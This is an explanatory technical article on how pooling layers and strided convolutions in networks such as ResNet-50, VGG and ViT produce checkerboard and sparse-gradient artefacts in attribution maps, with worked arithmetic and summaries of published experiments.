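# How pooling and strided convolutions distort attribution maps of convolutional networks

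## How convolutional networks shrink images and how attribution maps are made

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that processes an image by sliding small windows of weights across it, layer after layer, to produce a set of output scores. An image classifier has one score for each category it can name. An attribution map is an image-shaped array of numbers that estimate how much each position mattered to a chosen score. Displayed as a heatmap, it might show that a classifier's "cat" score depends on the ears, or that it depends on a watermark in the corner.

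Most convolutional networks shrink the image as they process it. The layers that shrink it leave their own patterns in attribution maps: checkerboards, weak or empty rows and columns along the bottom and right edges, and blocks too coarse to show detail. These patterns follow from fairly simple arithmetic about which positions a layer uses and how often it uses them.

### Convolution and pooling on a small grid

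The input to a layer is a grid of numbers, which for the first layer are pixel intensities. A kernel is a much smaller grid of weights. The layer places the kernel over the top-left corner of the input, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the products to get one output value. Then it moves the kernel along and does the same again. The resulting grid of outputs is a feature map. Here a 3×3 kernel passes over a 5×5 input:

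```
input          kernel      output, stride 1     output, stride 2

1 0 2 1 0      1 2 0        9 10  7              9  7
0 1 3 0 1      0 1 1        4 13  8             10  8
2 1 0 1 2      2 0 1       10  3  8
0 2 1 1 0
1 0 1 0 3
```

The top-left output is 9. The kernel's first row contributes 1·1 + 2·0 + 0·2 = 1, its second contributes 0·0 + 1·1 + 1·3 = 4, and its third contributes 2·2 + 0·1 + 1·0 = 4.

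The stride is the number of positions the kernel moves between one output and the next. The kernel fits on this grid in nine places at stride 1 and in four at stride 2. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, point out that a larger stride amounts to subsampling, so deleting every second row and column of the stride-1 output gives the stride-2 output. In the example, this leaves the four corners of the stride-1 output, which are 9, 7, 10 and 8.

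Padding is a border of extra values, usually zeros, that the layer adds around its input before applying the kernel. One ring of zeros turns the 5×5 grid into a 7×7 grid, so a 3×3 kernel at stride 1 produces a 5×5 output, the same size as the original input.

A colour image has three channels (red, green and blue), and a 3×3 kernel has separate weights for each, 27 in all. Each weight is multiplied by the pixel value at its position, and the 27 products are added into a single sum. A layer has many kernels, and each one produces its own feature map. Between convolutions the network usually applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

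A pooling layer slides a window too, but the window has no weights. Max pooling keeps the largest value in the window and average pooling keeps the mean. With a 2×2 window at stride 2, the 5×5 grid above becomes:

```
max pooling     average pooling

1 3             0.50  1.50
2 1             1.25  0.75
```

No window reaches the fifth row or column here, because the next step would go past the edge. Skipped rows and columns like these are one cause of blank edges in attribution maps. Pooling layers can also have padding. The max pooling layer in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, pads with negative infinity instead of zero, according to the *MaxPool2d* documentation, so a padded position can never be the maximum.

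A network's downsampling layers are its pooling layers and its convolutions with a stride above 1. They reduce the computation in later layers, and pooling also makes the output less sensitive to small shifts of the image.

### From 224 pixels to 7

The input size n, the padding p on each side, the kernel size k and the stride s determine the size of a layer's output along each axis.

output size = ⌊(n + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1

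A convolution with kernel size k, stride s and p positions of padding on each side turns an input n positions long into an output ⌊(n + 2p − k)/s⌋ + 1 positions long. The padded input has n + 2p positions. The kernel's first placement covers k of them, leaving n + 2p − k to move through in steps of s. The final 1 counts the first placement, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. Because of the rounding, inputs of different sizes can give outputs of the same size. In Dumoulin and Visin's example, a 3×3 kernel with stride 2 and one ring of padding turns both a 5×5 input and a 6×6 input into a 3×3 output.

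Researchers often test attribution methods on ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced it along with deeper and shallower versions. The network takes a 224×224 image and halves its height and width five times. The table follows the layer settings in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, the version many researchers download.

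| Part of the network | Kernel, stride, padding of the downsampling layer | Calculation | Output size | Total stride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 7, 2, 3 | ⌊223/2⌋ + 1 | 112 | 2 |
| Max pooling | 3, 2, 1 | ⌊111/2⌋ + 1 | 56 | 4 |
| Stage 1 | none | | 56 | 4 |
| Stage 2 | 3, 2, 1 | ⌊55/2⌋ + 1 | 28 | 8 |
| Stage 3 | 3, 2, 1 | ⌊27/2⌋ + 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Stage 4 | 3, 2, 1 | ⌊13/2⌋ + 1 | 7 | 32 |

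The total stride is the product of all strides so far. It is the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells of a feature map, which is 32 in the last map. Each cell depends on a region wider than this distance. After the first convolution and the max pooling, for instance, cells are 4 pixels apart but each depends on a patch 11 pixels wide, so neighbouring patches overlap heavily.

Every division in the table leaves a remainder, and that has consequences at the bottom and right edges. A 225-pixel image would leave none.

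Versions of ResNet-50 also differ in where they place the stride. In stages 2 to 4, the original design applies the stride of 2 in a 1×1 convolution, whereas PyTorch's version applies it in the 3×3 convolution that follows. The output sizes are identical, but a 1×1 kernel at stride 2 uses only one position in four, while a 3×3 kernel at stride 2 covers them all. Two networks called ResNet-50 can therefore leave different patterns in an attribution map, and a paper that gives only the name omits a relevant detail.

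As the maps shrink, their number grows. Kaiming He and colleagues doubled the number of filters whenever the height and width halved. This keeps the amount of computation in each layer about the same, because there are a quarter as many positions and each takes four times the computation. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 produces 2,048 feature maps of 7×7 cells. An average pooling layer then reduces each map to its mean, and the final layer computes 1,000 category scores as weighted sums of those means.

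### Gradient maps and the backward pass

A gradient map scores each pixel by the derivative of a chosen output with respect to that pixel, or how fast the output would change if the pixel became very slightly brighter. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented these maps for image classifiers as "saliency maps". A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, and its score is commonly the largest of their absolute values.

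Software computes all these derivatives in one backward pass, which is also used to train networks. The pass starts at the score and works back to the pixels. At each layer, it uses the chain rule to convert the derivatives of the score with respect to the layer's outputs into derivatives with respect to the layer's inputs.

For a convolution this conversion has a simple form. Write the input as one long list of numbers x and the output as a list y. Since every output is a weighted sum of inputs, the whole layer is a multiplication by a matrix, y = Cx. For the stride-2 example above, C has 4 rows and 25 columns. Each row belongs to one output and holds the nine kernel weights in the columns of the inputs that the kernel covered, with zeros everywhere else. If S is the score, the chain rule gives

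∂S/∂xⱼ = Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ · ∂S/∂yᵢ

which is multiplication by the transposed matrix Cᵀ, the same table with rows and columns swapped. Hence the name for the operation, transposed convolution.

In terms of the grid, each output stamps a copy of the kernel onto the patch it was computed from, scaled by that output's derivative, and the layer adds the stamps together. Suppose the derivatives of the score with respect to the four outputs are 1 (top left), 0, 0 and 3 (bottom right). The input then receives:

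```
1 2 0 0 0
0 1 1 0 0
2 0 4 6 0
0 0 0 3 3
0 0 6 0 3
```

The top-left corner contains the kernel, and the bottom-right corner contains the kernel times three. These copies overlap only at the centre, where 1 and 3 add up to 4. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) describes the same operation as each point painting a square in a larger image. When the squares overlap unevenly, some pixels get more paint than others, which causes checkerboard patterns.

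An equivalent method, given in PyTorch's *ConvTranspose2d* documentation, is to insert zeros between the values to undo the spacing of the stride, then run an ordinary convolution at stride 1. This restores the input's shape but cannot recover its values, so the operation is not a true inverse, as the documentation also warns. For that reason Dumoulin and Visin advise against the older name "deconvolution", though it still appears in much of the literature.

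The gradient grid above contains none of the values from the 5×5 input, because the backward pass through a convolution depends only on the kernel, the stride and the derivatives that arrive from later layers. Image content affects the gradient through ReLU and max pooling layers. A ReLU blocks the derivative wherever its input was negative, and a max pooling layer sends the whole derivative to the position that held the maximum. An average pooling layer divides the derivative equally over its window, so its backward pass, like a convolution's, does not depend on image content. A gradient map therefore mixes information about the image with information about the layers, without showing which is which.

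### Occlusion maps and Grad-CAM

An occlusion map is made without derivatives, by covering one patch of the image, usually with a plain grey square, running the network again and recording how far the score falls, then moving the square and repeating. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used this procedure to find which parts of a scene a classifier relied on. The result depends on the size of the square, its colour and the step between positions. The output-size formula also gives the number of positions. A 32-pixel square moving 16 pixels at a time over a 224-pixel image has 13 positions along each axis, so the map requires 169 extra runs of the network, while a gradient map requires a single backward pass. Occlusion uses no transposed convolution, but the altered image still passes through every downsampling layer.

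Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, works on the feature maps of a late layer instead of the pixels. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook that an AI model wrote under Birchfield's direction, describes the method in three steps. Grad-CAM first takes the derivative of the score with respect to every cell of every feature map in the layer. It then averages these derivatives over each map to get one weight per map. Finally, it adds up the feature maps using those weights and sets negative totals to zero. In ResNet-50, only an average and a weighted sum separate the last feature maps from the score, so the weight of each map is its weight in the network's final layer divided by 49, the number of cells in the map. The resulting heatmap also has only 49 values, in a 7×7 grid, which software stretches by a factor of 32 to produce the smooth overlay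 in the published picture.

### Architectural artefacts

An architectural artefact is a pattern in an attribution map that comes from the structure of the network's layers, not from the content of the image. Kernel sizes, strides, padding and input size determine where the pattern appears and how often it repeats. The trained weights can make it stronger or fainter.

In *Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks*, Alsallakh, Wang and colleagues (2021) looked for such patterns by feeding networks a completely uniform image and averaging the feature maps at each layer. Lines, grids and checkerboards appeared in the maps, even though the image had no edges or objects. The study examined feature maps and learned weights, not attribution maps, so it shows only that layer arithmetic can create structure inside a network. Separate measurements are needed to determine whether that structure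 reaches attribution maps, and how strongly.

An attribution map with an artefact may still be accurate, because the network may really be less sensitive to some pixels than to their neighbours. For example, if no kernel position covers the last column of an image, the gradient there is correctly zero, because repainting that column in any colour would not change the score. Odena and colleagues interpret checkerboards in gradients this way, as a sign that the network responds much more to some pixels than to others "for no good reason", which would make the fault the network's rather than the map's.

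The other possibility is that the map misrepresents what the network uses. A Grad-CAM heatmap stretched from a 7×7 grid assigns a value to every pixel, although the method computed only one value per grid cell. Gradient maps can also mislead, even though each derivative is exact, because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change to one pixel, while objects in photographs cover thousands of pixels. Changing a whole patch can affect the score about equally wherever the patch lies, even when the derivatives inside it alternate between large and small. In that case, the alternation doesn't show which parts of the object matter.

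An attribution map can describe a network correctly and still be misread, as an experiment by Birchfield illustrates. The pattern in this experiment came from training, not from the architecture. Birchfield trained a small network to tell cats from automobiles, with a 5×5 white square in the top-left corner of every automobile picture. The network classified 98.0% of test images correctly when the automobiles had the square and 63.0% when they did not, so it had plainly come to depend on that corner. On images without the square, the brightest point of the gradient map still fell in the corner 56% of the time, and that of the Grad-CAM map 92% of the time. The maps are probably right about where this network is sensitive, but it would be wrong to read them as showing where the evidence lies in those photographs, since the corner held only background.

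The same checkerboard or blank edge can belong to either case, depending on the network and the attribution method, so its appearance doesn't show which case applies. Finding out requires altering, by the same amount, the pixels that the map marks as important and those it marks as unimportant, and comparing the resulting changes in the score.

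## Checkerboard patterns from strided convolutions

Gradient maps of convolutional networks often have a regular grid in which bright and dim pixels alternate every two, four or eight positions. One cause is that copies of the kernel overlap unevenly in the backward pass. The kernel size and stride determine how uneven the overlap is.

### Counting overlaps

Take a kernel three positions wide that moves two positions at a time along a single row:

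```
position         1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9

output 1         x  x  x
output 2               x  x  x
output 3                     x  x  x
output 4                           x  x  x

times covered    1  1  2  1  2  1  2  1  1
```

Away from the ends, the kernel covers every second position twice and the positions in between once. If all the weights are 1 and every output has the same derivative, the gradient has exactly this pattern. On an image the counts for the two axes multiply:

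```
1 2 1 2
2 4 2 4
1 2 1 2
2 4 2 4
```

A quarter of the positions now have a count of 4, half a count of 2, and a quarter a count of 1. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* gives the general rule that the overlap is uneven whenever the stride does not divide the kernel size.

Le and Borji (2017) show in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* that a kernel of size k with stride s covers each position k/s times along each axis, rounded down or up. A kernel of size 5 with stride 2 covers positions two or three times along each axis, so in two dimensions it covers them 4, 6 or 9 times. For the first convolution of ResNet-50, which has a kernel of size 7 and stride 2, the counts range from 9 to 16. The unevenness shrinks as the kernel grows, so with a stride of 2, the common kernel size of 3 gives the most uneven coverage of any odd size above 1.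 Le and Borji thought it unclear in 2017 whether the disparity caused any practical problems.

### Stacked layers

With several layers, we count the paths from each input pixel to the output through the network's connections. Suppose two consecutive layers each have kernel size 3 and stride 2. The positions in the feature map between them have path counts of 1, 2, 1, 2, as above. An input pixel that feeds only one of these positions has the same path count as that position, and a pixel that feeds two neighbouring positions has the sum of their counts, 1 + 2 = 3. Along one axis, the input pixels therefore have path counts of 1, 3, 2, 3, repeating every four pixels.

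Each further layer repeats the step. Keep the old sequence and insert between every two neighbours their sum.

| Layers with kernel 3, stride 2 | Path counts along one axis | Repeats every | Largest to smallest count in two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 2 pixels | 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 2, 3 | 4 pixels | 9 to 1 |
| 3 | 1, 4, 3, 5, 2, 5, 3, 4 | 8 pixels | 25 to 1 |

After three layers, one pixel in 64 has a single path and one in 16 has 25 paths. With five such layers, as many as the halvings in ResNet-50, the ratio would be 169 to 1. *Are Convolutional Networks Inherently Foveated?*, by Alsallakh, Miglani and colleagues, gives a simpler formula for the largest count, the product of ⌈k/s⌉² over all layers. For three layers this comes to 64, but the true count is 25. The formula gives only an upper bound because it multiplies the larger counts from every layer, and two neighbouring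 positions never both have the larger count.

Real networks also have stride-1 layers between the strided ones, which even out the pattern. A stride-1 kernel of three equal weights replaces each value by the sum of itself and its two neighbours, which turns 1, 2, 1, 2 into 5, 4, 5, 4. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.25, and the bright and dim positions change places. A second such layer reduces the ratio to 14 to 13. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* also describes stride-1 layers as quite effective at damping the pattern, but not at removing it completely. These layers damp the pattern only if their weights are reasonably smooth. A kernel such as −1, 2, −1, which responds to fine detail, amplifies an alternating pattern.

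The strided layer nearest the image therefore matters most, because no layer between it and the pixels can smooth its pattern. In ResNet-50, the first two layers are a 7×7 convolution and a 3×3 max pooling, both with stride 2. If we treat the pooling layer as using every value in its window, the path counts along each axis repeat as 5, 6, 4, 6. The most connected pixels then have 36 paths and the least connected have 16, a ratio of 2.25 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 for two 3×3 layers.

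### Strides that skip positions

When the kernel is smaller than the stride, the convolution skips some input positions, and those positions get no gradient through it. A 1×1 convolution with stride 2, for example, skips three in every four positions.

ResNets contain 1×1 convolutions with stride 2, which use only a quarter of their input positions. Each ResNet block has a shortcut that carries the block's input past its convolutions, and where the block halves the feature map's height and width, the shortcut is a convolution of this kind. In PyTorch's version, the block's main branch has its stride in a 3×3 convolution, which passes gradient to every position. The shortcut uses the quarter of positions that the 3×3 kernel covers only once, so it partly evens out the number of gradient paths per position, though not necessarily the size of the gradient. In the original ResNet-50, the main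 branch also has its stride in a 1×1 convolution, so both branches use the same quarter of the positions, and the gradient at the other three quarters is exactly zero.

These positions are in a feature map, not in the image. The convolutions before the block spread the gradient over neighbouring positions as it propagates back to the image, so a pixel-level attribution map shows weak and strong pixels instead of blank ones. An attribution map computed at the feature map itself shows the zeros.

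Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) encountered the effect in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* while reconstructing images from a network's activations. They adjusted the pixels by gradient descent until the activations matched those of the original image, and the reconstructions were noisy. The noise appeared even in a ResNet34 with random weights, so training can't have caused it. Their comparison network replaced strided convolutions with bilinear downsampling, which averages neighbouring values, so the comparison doesn't show whether the noise comes from the shortcut, the 3×3 convolution beside it, or both.

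The same experiments suggest indirectly that networks with similar strides respond weakly to similar pixels. For animal photographs reconstructed from an early stage of a ResNet50, plain gradient descent scored higher than an image generator when a ResNet34 was used to measure the match (a cosine similarity of 0.974 against 0.954), but lower when VGG-19, which downsamples by max pooling, was used (0.722 against 0.801). Errors at pixels to which the ResNets respond weakly would produce this reversal, but other differences between VGG-19 and the ResNets might also explain it.

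### Even overlap with unequal weights

Even overlap does not guarantee an even gradient. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give a small example with a 16×16 image of ones and a 2×2 kernel whose weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1. With stride 2 the kernel covers each pixel exactly once. The gradient of the sum of all outputs is nevertheless periodic. Counting rows and columns from 1, it is −1 at every pixel in an even row and an even column, and 1 everywhere else.

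One pixel in every four is only ever multiplied by the weight −1. A pixel's phase is its position within the repeating cell that the stride creates. With stride 2, there are two phases along each axis, even and odd, and so four in an image. Pixels in each phase are multiplied only by that phase's own subset of the weights. In this example, the pattern would vanish from a map that shows absolute values, as many gradient maps do, but it would remain if the last weight were 0.5 instead of −1.

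A general condition follows from writing out the backward pass. Suppose all outputs along a row have the same derivative g. A position then receives g times the sum of the weights that can lie over it, which are the weights of its phase:

∂S/∂xⱼ = g · (sum of all weights wₘ for which j − m is a multiple of s)

So the gradient is uniform if and only if the weights of every phase have the same sum. With stride 2, the first and third weights of a size-3 kernel belong to one phase and the second weight to the other. The kernel [1, 1, 1] produces a checkerboard because its phase sums are 2 and 1, while [1, 2, 1] produces none because both its sums are 2, even though its overlap is just as uneven. Counting overlaps is the special case where all weights are 1.

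Signal-processing engineers knew this condition from work on enlarging signals and images, long before neural networks were common. *Checkerboard artifacts free convolutional neural networks* (Sugawara, Shiota and Kiya, 2019) applied it to neural networks. In the paper's terms, the "polyphase filters" of a kernel must all have the same "DC value", meaning the weights of each phase must have the same sum.

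Kinoshita and Kiya (2020), in *Fixed Smooth Convolutional Layer for Avoiding Checkerboard Artifacts in CNNs*, state the condition as a factorisation. The kernel must be the convolution of some other kernel with a block of equal weights as wide as the stride. For example, the kernel 1, 2, 1 meets the condition for stride 2 because it is the convolution of 1, 1 with 1, 1. The two versions of the condition are equivalent along one axis. Kinoshita and Kiya also tested a small classifier with four stride-2 convolutions by passing a constant gradient backward through the second of these. This produced a checkerboard, so that layer's weights did not satisfy the condition.

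Ordinary training doesn't enforce equal sums. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* reports that image-generating networks have difficulty learning weights that balance an uneven overlap, and that networks with even overlap often learn kernels that cause similar patterns. Both observations are about the forward pass of transposed convolutions, which uses the same arithmetic as the backward pass of a strided convolution.

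The condition is hardest to meet when the kernel is as large as the stride. ConvNeXt, a convolutional classifier, begins with a 4×4 convolution with stride 4. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, begins by cutting the image into patches of 16×16 pixels and multiplying each by a weight matrix, which is the same as a 16×16 convolution with stride 16. The overlap is even because the kernel covers each pixel once, but each phase has only one weight per filter and colour channel. These weights are equal only if the filter is flat and just averages its patch, so a filter that detects an edge or a texture cannot satisfy the condition. The contributions of many filters might cancel out by chance, but the architecture does not ensure this.

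Such a network can leave two kinds of pattern. The weights create a texture that repeats from patch to patch, and the gradient can also jump at every patch border because no kernel position straddles two patches. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compared the transformer ViT-B/16 with a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, using pixel-gradient maps that relate a test image to a training image. It found a visible patchwork in ViT-B/16 and traced it to the patch-embedding step. Each map was an average over 20 copies of the image with random noise added, a common way of smoothing gradient maps. This averaging can't remove the grid because the patch borders are in the same place in every copy.

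### Path-count maps

Counting paths by hand soon becomes impractical for a whole network. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) count them with a backward pass. They set every weight in the network to 1, add up the outputs of the last convolutional layer and compute the gradient of this sum with respect to the input. The derivative along each path is the product of its weights, which is now 1, so the gradient at a pixel, which sums over all its paths, equals the number of paths. Plotting these counts as an image gives a path-count map, which they call a "foveation map".

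VGG-19 has stride-1 convolutions and five max pooling layers with kernel 2 and stride 2, so the stride always divides the kernel size. Its path-count map is smooth away from the borders. When Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues enlarged the pooling kernel from 2 to 3 and changed nothing else, a checkerboard appeared. Their maps of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 also have one, caused by the 3×3 kernels with stride 2.

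A path-count map requires no images or training and shows where a pattern can arise and how often it repeats. It is a poor guide to the pattern's strength, because trained weights are both positive and negative, so the contributions of different paths partly cancel. If the weights were independent random numbers with a mean of zero, the typical size of the gradient would grow with the square root of the path count, and the 25 to 1 ratio in path counts for three stacked layers would become a 5 to 1 ratio in gradient size. A path-count map also doesn't show patterns that come from the weights alone. It is perfectly even for the 2×2 kernel with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 and for the first layer of a vision transformer, though both produce such patterns.

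### The dead pixel test

Averaging a trained network's gradients over many images shows how uneven its sensitivity is across pixels. The gradient for a single photograph mostly reflects that photograph's content. Over many varied photographs the content averages out, so a pattern that still alternates from one pixel to the next must come from the network.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, measured how sensitive ImageNet-trained networks are to each pixel position. They tested ResNets and two variants, the wider Wide-ResNet and ResNeXt, which splits its convolutions into parallel groups. For each image, they computed the derivative of the output with respect to every pixel, averaged it over the three colour channels and set negative values to zero. They then averaged the results over all images to get one number, R, for each pixel position.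 If negative values were kept, positive and negative gradients from different images would cancel, and a sensitive pixel could look insensitive.

The resulting picture for ResNeXt-101 has a checkerboard pattern. Kim and colleagues call the weak positions "partially dead" pixels because they contribute little to the output whatever the image shows. They attribute the pattern to odd-sized kernels with stride 2, which these networks use in the first convolution, the max pooling layer and the blocks that halve the resolution of the feature maps.

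Two indices measure the imbalance. L₁ is the average absolute difference between neighbouring values of R along both axes. L₂ is the average absolute second difference, or how much the difference changes from one step to the next. A steady slope, such as the gradual fading of R towards the edges of the image, adds to L₁ but little to L₂. An alternation of 1, 2, 1, 2 adds 1 per step to L₁ and 2 per step to L₂. As defined, neither index is normalised by the overall size of R, so a network with smaller gradients everywhere also has lower values.

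Kim and colleagues then tried to remove the pattern with what they call kernel padding. They enlarged the odd-sized kernels in the strided layers to even sizes, such as 7×7 to 8×8 and 3×3 to 4×4, by adding a row of zeros at the bottom and a column of zeros on the right. The added zeros don't change the convolution's output, so the network keeps what it has learned. They fine-tuned the padded networks on Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 categories, during which the added weights could change. Afterward, the checkerboard was gone from the averaged gradients of ResNeXt-101, and both indices had fallen in all the networks tested.

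The even kernel size can't be the whole explanation for the convolutions. Adding the zeros gives a convolution even overlap but leaves its gradient unchanged, so the checkerboard is still there at first. The pattern can fade only once training has changed the weights and brought the sums for the phases closer together. Even overlap makes this easier because each phase then has the same number of weights.

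Removing the imbalance had a cost on one task and a benefit on another:

| Network | Caltech-101 accuracy, original kernels | Caltech-101 accuracy, padded kernels | Small-object task, epochs with original kernels | Small-object task, epochs with padded kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 95.28% | 94.07% | 28.2 | 10.2 |
| Wide-ResNet-101-2 | 95.14% | 94.09% | 28.0 | 14.2 |
| ResNeXt-101-32x8d | 95.58% | 94.75% | 21.8 | 8.8 |

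On Caltech-101, accuracy fell by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points, averaged over three runs. Kim and colleagues suggest that the imbalance helps training, much as randomly switching off parts of a network does, and call it a "feature" for ordinary classification. A simpler possibility is that any change to the layers of a pretrained network reduces its accuracy somewhat. For instance, enlarging the max pooling layer's window changes its output at once, because the layer has no weights to fill with zeros. Kinoshita and Kiya trained networks from scratch with a fixed smoothing layer before each strided convolution and found higher accuracy without the checkerboard. It is therefore hard to say that the imbalance is useful.

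The small-object task was to tell whether an 8×8 square at a random place in a photograph was black or red. Kim and colleagues trained the networks from scratch and recorded the epoch (one pass through the training images) in which test accuracy first exceeded 90%. Networks with padded kernels reached that level 13 to 18 epochs sooner, averaged over five runs. The researchers' explanation is that when sensitivity varies from pixel to pixel, a network has trouble distinguishing a large change at a pixel it is less sensitive to from a small change at a pixel it is more sensitive to.

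The speed-up is large, but the explanation fits this task less well than it would fit a change to a single pixel. An 8×8 square contains every phase of a pattern that repeats every 2, 4 or 8 pixels, and contains each phase equally often wherever the square lies. If the output were simply a sum of pixel values weighted by sensitivity, those patterns would not affect the output. Rescaling the images during training weakens this argument somewhat, and patterns with a longer period could still matter. The larger kernels also have more weights and cover more of the image, which may itself help. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023) add in the later journal version, *Dead pixel test using effective receptive field*, that networks are vulnerable when noise or a small box falls on dead pixels.

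The 2021 paper concludes that a gradient map is suitable for finding the pixels that contribute to the network's output, but not for judging how important a pixel is in itself, because every value includes the network's own checkerboard pattern.

### Changing the strided layer

Averaged gradients show that the pattern comes from the network, but showing that the strided layers cause it requires changing those layers and checking whether the pattern changes.

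*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* reported an early experiment of this kind in 2016 with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator network produces images and a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones. The generator learns from the discriminator's gradients, so a grid in those gradients can appear in the images. The generated images had a strong pattern that repeated every two pixels when the discriminator's first layer was a stride-2 convolution, and a very mild one when that layer was an ordinary convolution. The evidence is a set of sample images without measurements, but it fits the expectation that the strided layer nearest the pixels matters most.

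The same article describes a related effect in DeepDream, a program that repeatedly alters a picture along the gradient to strengthen a network's response. If the picture stays in a fixed position, it develops a severe grid. Shifting it slightly before each step reduces the grid, because the input positions with the strongest gradients then fall on different parts of the picture. The grid therefore depends on input position rather than on the picture's content. The article attributes the less regular part of the remaining noise to max pooling.

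Sugawara and colleagues found a checkerboard pattern in the gradient at the first downsampling layer of a 110-layer ResNet. The pattern disappeared when they trained the network with the block of equal weights built into its strided convolutions.

*Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) studied B-cos networks, which for any given image amount to a single matrix multiplication. Multiplying each pixel by its entry in that matrix gives its contribution to the diagnosis, and these contributions form an attribution map. The maps had severe grids, which disappeared when the researchers replaced each stride-2 convolution with a stride-1 convolution followed by a downsampling step that first filters out fine detail, and retrained the networks. On a pneumonia dataset, the overlap between the maps and the boxes that mark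 the disease rose from 4.7% to about 10% for a ResNet-50 version and from 1.4% to about 2% for a ConvNeXt version. Both overlaps remained low, but the grids had evidently been obscuring some of the information in the maps.

Arya and colleagues explain the grids as a result of aliasing in the forward pass. When a layer keeps only every second value, detail too fine for the smaller feature map reappears as a false coarse pattern, like the moiré in a photo of a screen. The phase-sum explanation, which concerns the backward direction, could also account for the grids, because the matrix of a B-cos network contains the same strided steps that produce checkerboards in gradients. Filtering before downsampling both reduces aliasing and evens out the phase sums, so the experiment shows that the strided convolutions are responsible but doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

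The basic explanation has not changed since 2016. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) still lists periodic patterns from unevenly weighted kernels as a known effect and one reason to correct the backward signal in ResNets, a DenseNet and a ConvNeXt.

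## Sparse and high-frequency gradients from max pooling

Max pooling sends each window's whole gradient to the largest value in that window, so the gradient breaks up into isolated spikes. The positions of these spikes depend on the image, whereas the pattern from a strided convolution stays at the same pixels for every image.

### The backward pass through one window

Take a 2×2 max pool with stride 2 on a 4×4 feature map, and suppose the derivatives that arrive from later layers are 4, 8, 12 and 4. The last column shows what average pooling would do with the same derivatives:

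```
input       derivatives    gradient,        gradient,
                           max pooling      average pooling

1 3 0 2      4  8           0  4  0  0      1 1 2 2
2 0 1 5     12  4           0  0  0  8      1 1 2 2
6 1 2 4                    12  0  0  4      3 3 1 1
0 2 3 1                     0  0  0  0      3 3 1 1
```

The top-left window contains 1, 3, 2 and 0, so max pooling passes the whole derivative, 4, to the 3. Average pooling gives each of the four positions a quarter of it. Both gradients are exact. Under max pooling, a tiny change to the 3 changes the pooled output by the same amount, and a tiny change to the 1, 2 or 0 has no effect.

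Each gradient sums to 28, but the sum of squares is 240 for max pooling and 60 for average pooling. The max pooling gradient equals the average pooling gradient plus deviations, which with 2×2 windows always account for three quarters of its sum of squares. The deviations sum to zero within each window, so they alternate in sign over one or two positions, and blurring the map almost removes them.

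Fourier analysis, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, gives the same result. The finest wave on a pixel grid alternates at every pixel, so its frequency is half a cycle per pixel. Along one axis, average pooling replaces each derivative with two equal halves, which multiplies a wave of frequency f by cos(πf). This factor is 1 for the coarsest waves, 0.71 at a quarter of a cycle per pixel and 0 at half a cycle. Max pooling replaces each derivative with a single spike, which contains all frequencies equally, so unlike average pooling it enlarges the gradient without smoothing it.

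The zeros are in a feature map, not in the image, as with the positions that a strided convolution skips. The first pooling layer of VGG16, a classifier with 13 convolutions and five max pooling layers, has 64 feature maps, each with its own maxima. The sum of their contributions gives a pixel-level attribution map a grainy texture.

### Overlapping windows

In ResNet-50's max pooling layer, neighbouring 3×3 windows overlap. If a value in the corner shared by four windows is the largest in all of them, it receives the sum of four derivatives, and the other 24 positions in a 5×5 feature map receive zero. A PyTorch forum user mistook such a sum for a bug, in a thread titled *MaxPool2D Bug in Backward Pass*, because one gradient value matched none of the incoming derivatives. With stride 2, there is one window for every four positions, so at least three quarters of the positions receive zero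 gradient, whatever the window size.

Overlapping windows also leave a fixed pattern. If each of the nine positions in a window is equally likely to hold the maximum, a position that lies in m windows receives, on average, m/9 of a typical derivative. Since m is 1, 2 or 4, the average gradient has the same checkerboard pattern as the gradient of a 3×3 convolution with equal weights.

Real feature maps can make the imbalance worse because neighbouring values are similar. Where the values rise steadily along a diagonal, the maximum of every window is in a corner. These corners, which four windows share, receive the whole gradient, and the other three quarters of the positions receive none.

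### Ties

When several positions in a window share the largest value, the derivative of the maximum is undefined, so software has to choose one. Boustany (2024), in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, notes that the common libraries pass the whole gradient to the first of the tied positions. TensorFlow's GPU code normally replaces the current maximum only when a later value is strictly greater, which has the same effect if it reads the window in order. Apple's documentation for Metal Performance Shaders' *MPSCNNPoolingMaxGradient* says only that the software picks one of the tied positions.

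Functions that compute a maximum outside a pooling layer may handle ties differently. PyTorch's *torch.amax* divides the gradient equally among tied values. According to the documentation for PaddlePaddle's *amax*, that function also divides the gradient, while the library's ordinary maximum function passes it to all tied values. Building a pooling layer from one of these functions can therefore change a network's attribution map without changing its outputs.

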